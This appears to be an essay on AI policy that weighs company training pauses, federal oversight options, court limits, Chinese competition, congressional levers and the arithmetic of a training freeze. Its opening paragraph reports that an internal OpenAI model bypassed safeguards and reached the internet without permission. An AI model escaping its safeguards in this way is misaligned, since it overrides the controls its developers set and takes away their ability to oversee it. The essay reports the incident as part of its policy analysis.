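In August, OpenAI said it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling" to meet its own security standards, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. The company paused again in September after an internal model bypassed safeguards and reached the internet without permission.

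Amodei disclosed Anthropic's delay in an essay on November 30. He wrote that no safety incident had caused it and that the company would extend it if security had not improved enough by January, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable, though Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. Smaller experiments have continued and will make up for part of the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

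Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed in an essay limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with safeguards required at each level. They did not announce a new pause with it. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI said its September pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it wanted common standards so careful companies don't lose to faster ones.

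If the largest private training run grows fivefold a year, it grows about 20% in six weeks. A six-week delay is therefore modest, but none of the federal actions in the table required any delay in training. The companies may partly have been trying to prevent stricter laws, so the federal government could have influenced them without ordering anything. Simpler explanations include the security incidents and pressure from the companies' own staff.

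### Expertise, courts and foreign rivals

One objection to the cost argument is that officials can't constrain AI sensibly without experts and inside information. The Fable case partly supports this. If Anthropic's account is right, officials cut off a product with hundreds of millions of users over a weakness that many other models shared. With better evaluators, they might have known this before they sent the letter.

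But the number of experts needed is fairly small. CAISI already has much of the government's relevant expertise, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). A hundred more evaluators at Anthropic's average cost per employee would cost $130 million a year, far less than a research program, though CAISI's recruitment problems would apply to them too. Evaluators can also use a company's own models and computers, as Anthropic has offered. Relying on that offer is risky, because a developer that chooses what inspectors see can hide things from them.

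The government can also demand information. In 2023, the Biden administration used the Defense Production Act to require reports on training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Such reports would help the government notice a large training run early, but not judge how dangerous the model was. Enforcing a blunt limit on computing power therefore takes much less expertise than judging whether a particular model is safe to release.

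Courts are a more serious limit. In the Anthropic cases, the government lost under one statute and won under another, and a full-court rehearing could reverse its win. Requiring a license to publish model parameters would also raise a free-speech question. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code, but courts might treat parameters differently because they are numbers produced by a machine. However, a constraint can have most of its effect before a judge decides whether it is legal. The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude has remained in place through nine months of litigation, and the Fable controls ended before any court could rule on them.

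Companies might also move abroad. They could register a new headquarters quickly, but replacing gigawatts of data centers would take longer, and the government could refuse to license exports of the chips they would need. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues found that about three-quarters of the computing power in their dataset was in the United States. Moving would be a poor way to escape a pause of a few months, but it would be more attractive if the restrictions seemed permanent.

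Developers already abroad are a bigger problem. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. An American pause much longer than that could let a Chinese company take the lead. The gap might take more than seven months to close, since Chinese developers learn from American models and would have fewer new ones to copy. Washington can slow American developers on its own, but it would probably need China's agreement to slow AI development worldwide for long.

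### What the new Congress could do

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, but they can't easily pass an AI law. A minority of senators can filibuster most bills. Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation, according to El Cronista, and overriding his veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber.

Congress has some options that don't need the president's signature. Committees can hold hearings and subpoena companies for documents, though a company may resist in court. The Senate can refuse to confirm the president's nominees. Congress can also decline to fund federal AI programs, but that would constrain the government more than private developers.

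Congress may have a better chance of changing companies' behavior if it attaches conditions to bills the president badly wants, such as the annual defense bill. For example, lawmakers could bar the Pentagon from buying models that haven't passed certain tests, or from punishing a supplier for openly stated restrictions. Trump could still veto the bill, but he would lose the parts he wanted.

Amodei has proposed a much stronger federal law. UA.News reports that it would have five main parts:

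- companies assess the risks before training and internal use as well as before release, and report serious incidents;
- government agencies or licensed auditors test models, and a regulator can block a release;
- outside evaluators work inside each company;
- a waiting period limits the use of new models to build better ones;
- a limit on computing power, or on training beyond set levels of capability, slows development directly.

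A longer Chinese version, UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, describes the opposition. Critics accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that protect established companies from competitors. Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects a slowdown, and his company would sell fewer chips if developers trained less. Amodei says the rules should cover only companies at or near the frontier, but he leaves a regulator to decide which companies qualify, and the risk to newcomers depends heavily on that decision.

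Congress could also make it easier for AI companies to slow down voluntarily, at almost no cost. An agreement among competitors to slow down might violate antitrust law, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether one would be legal. A narrow exemption would let companies coordinate safety delays, and it would not require a new regulator. Lawmakers would have to write it carefully, since companies could use the same meetings to fix prices.

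### Could a freeze let a federal program catch up?

If Washington can slow private developers but struggles to match them, it could try to lead by stopping them until its own program catches up. The earlier schedules for the $50 billion federal cluster give a rough idea of how long this would take.

Suppose that four-fifths of the money buys hardware, the share Berg and Ho used. On the fast schedule, the agency buys in 2027, after two years of 30% annual improvement in chips. Using the same assumptions about precision and utilization as their calculation, the cluster completes:

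$40 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 1.69 × 2 × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds = about 1.0 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days.

On the ordinary schedule, better chips raise this to 1.5 × 10²⁸. A freeze would have to begin when the largest private run reached that size and continue until the federal run finished.

| Federal schedule | Run finishes | Freeze needed if private runs grow 5 times a year | Freeze needed if they grow 2.5 times a year |
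|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | December 2028 | About 18 months | About 6 weeks |
| Ordinary | June 2030 | Almost 3 years | About 14 months |

These estimates are optimistic because they assume the whole cluster works as soon as the first computers do. They also use Grok 4 as the baseline, though unpublished runs may have used more computing power. Matching a run's computing power also wouldn't give the program the developer's methods. During a freeze on large runs, private researchers could keep improving their algorithms with smaller ones. If Congress banned those too, some researchers might join the federal program, since it would be the only place in the country where they could do frontier work.

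A freeze would also leave developers with spare chips that the program could rent, and suppliers might offer a federal buyer better prices. But the hyperscalers would still want chips to run existing models, and a badly timed freeze could bankrupt a company whose staff or data centers the program needed.

Winning political support for a freeze might be harder than the engineering. People who want a freeze because frontier AI is dangerous would have to accept the government building the most capable system itself. A federal program would need an exemption even from the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, as described. People who oppose a freeze because they think it would help China would have even less reason to support one likely to last 18 months.

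The federal lead could also be very short. Developers would keep their staff and most of their chips, and could start a larger training run the day the freeze ended. If that run took 100 days, they might be ahead again as soon as it finished. To stay ahead, the government would have to keep the freeze in place or buy computers as fast as its rivals.
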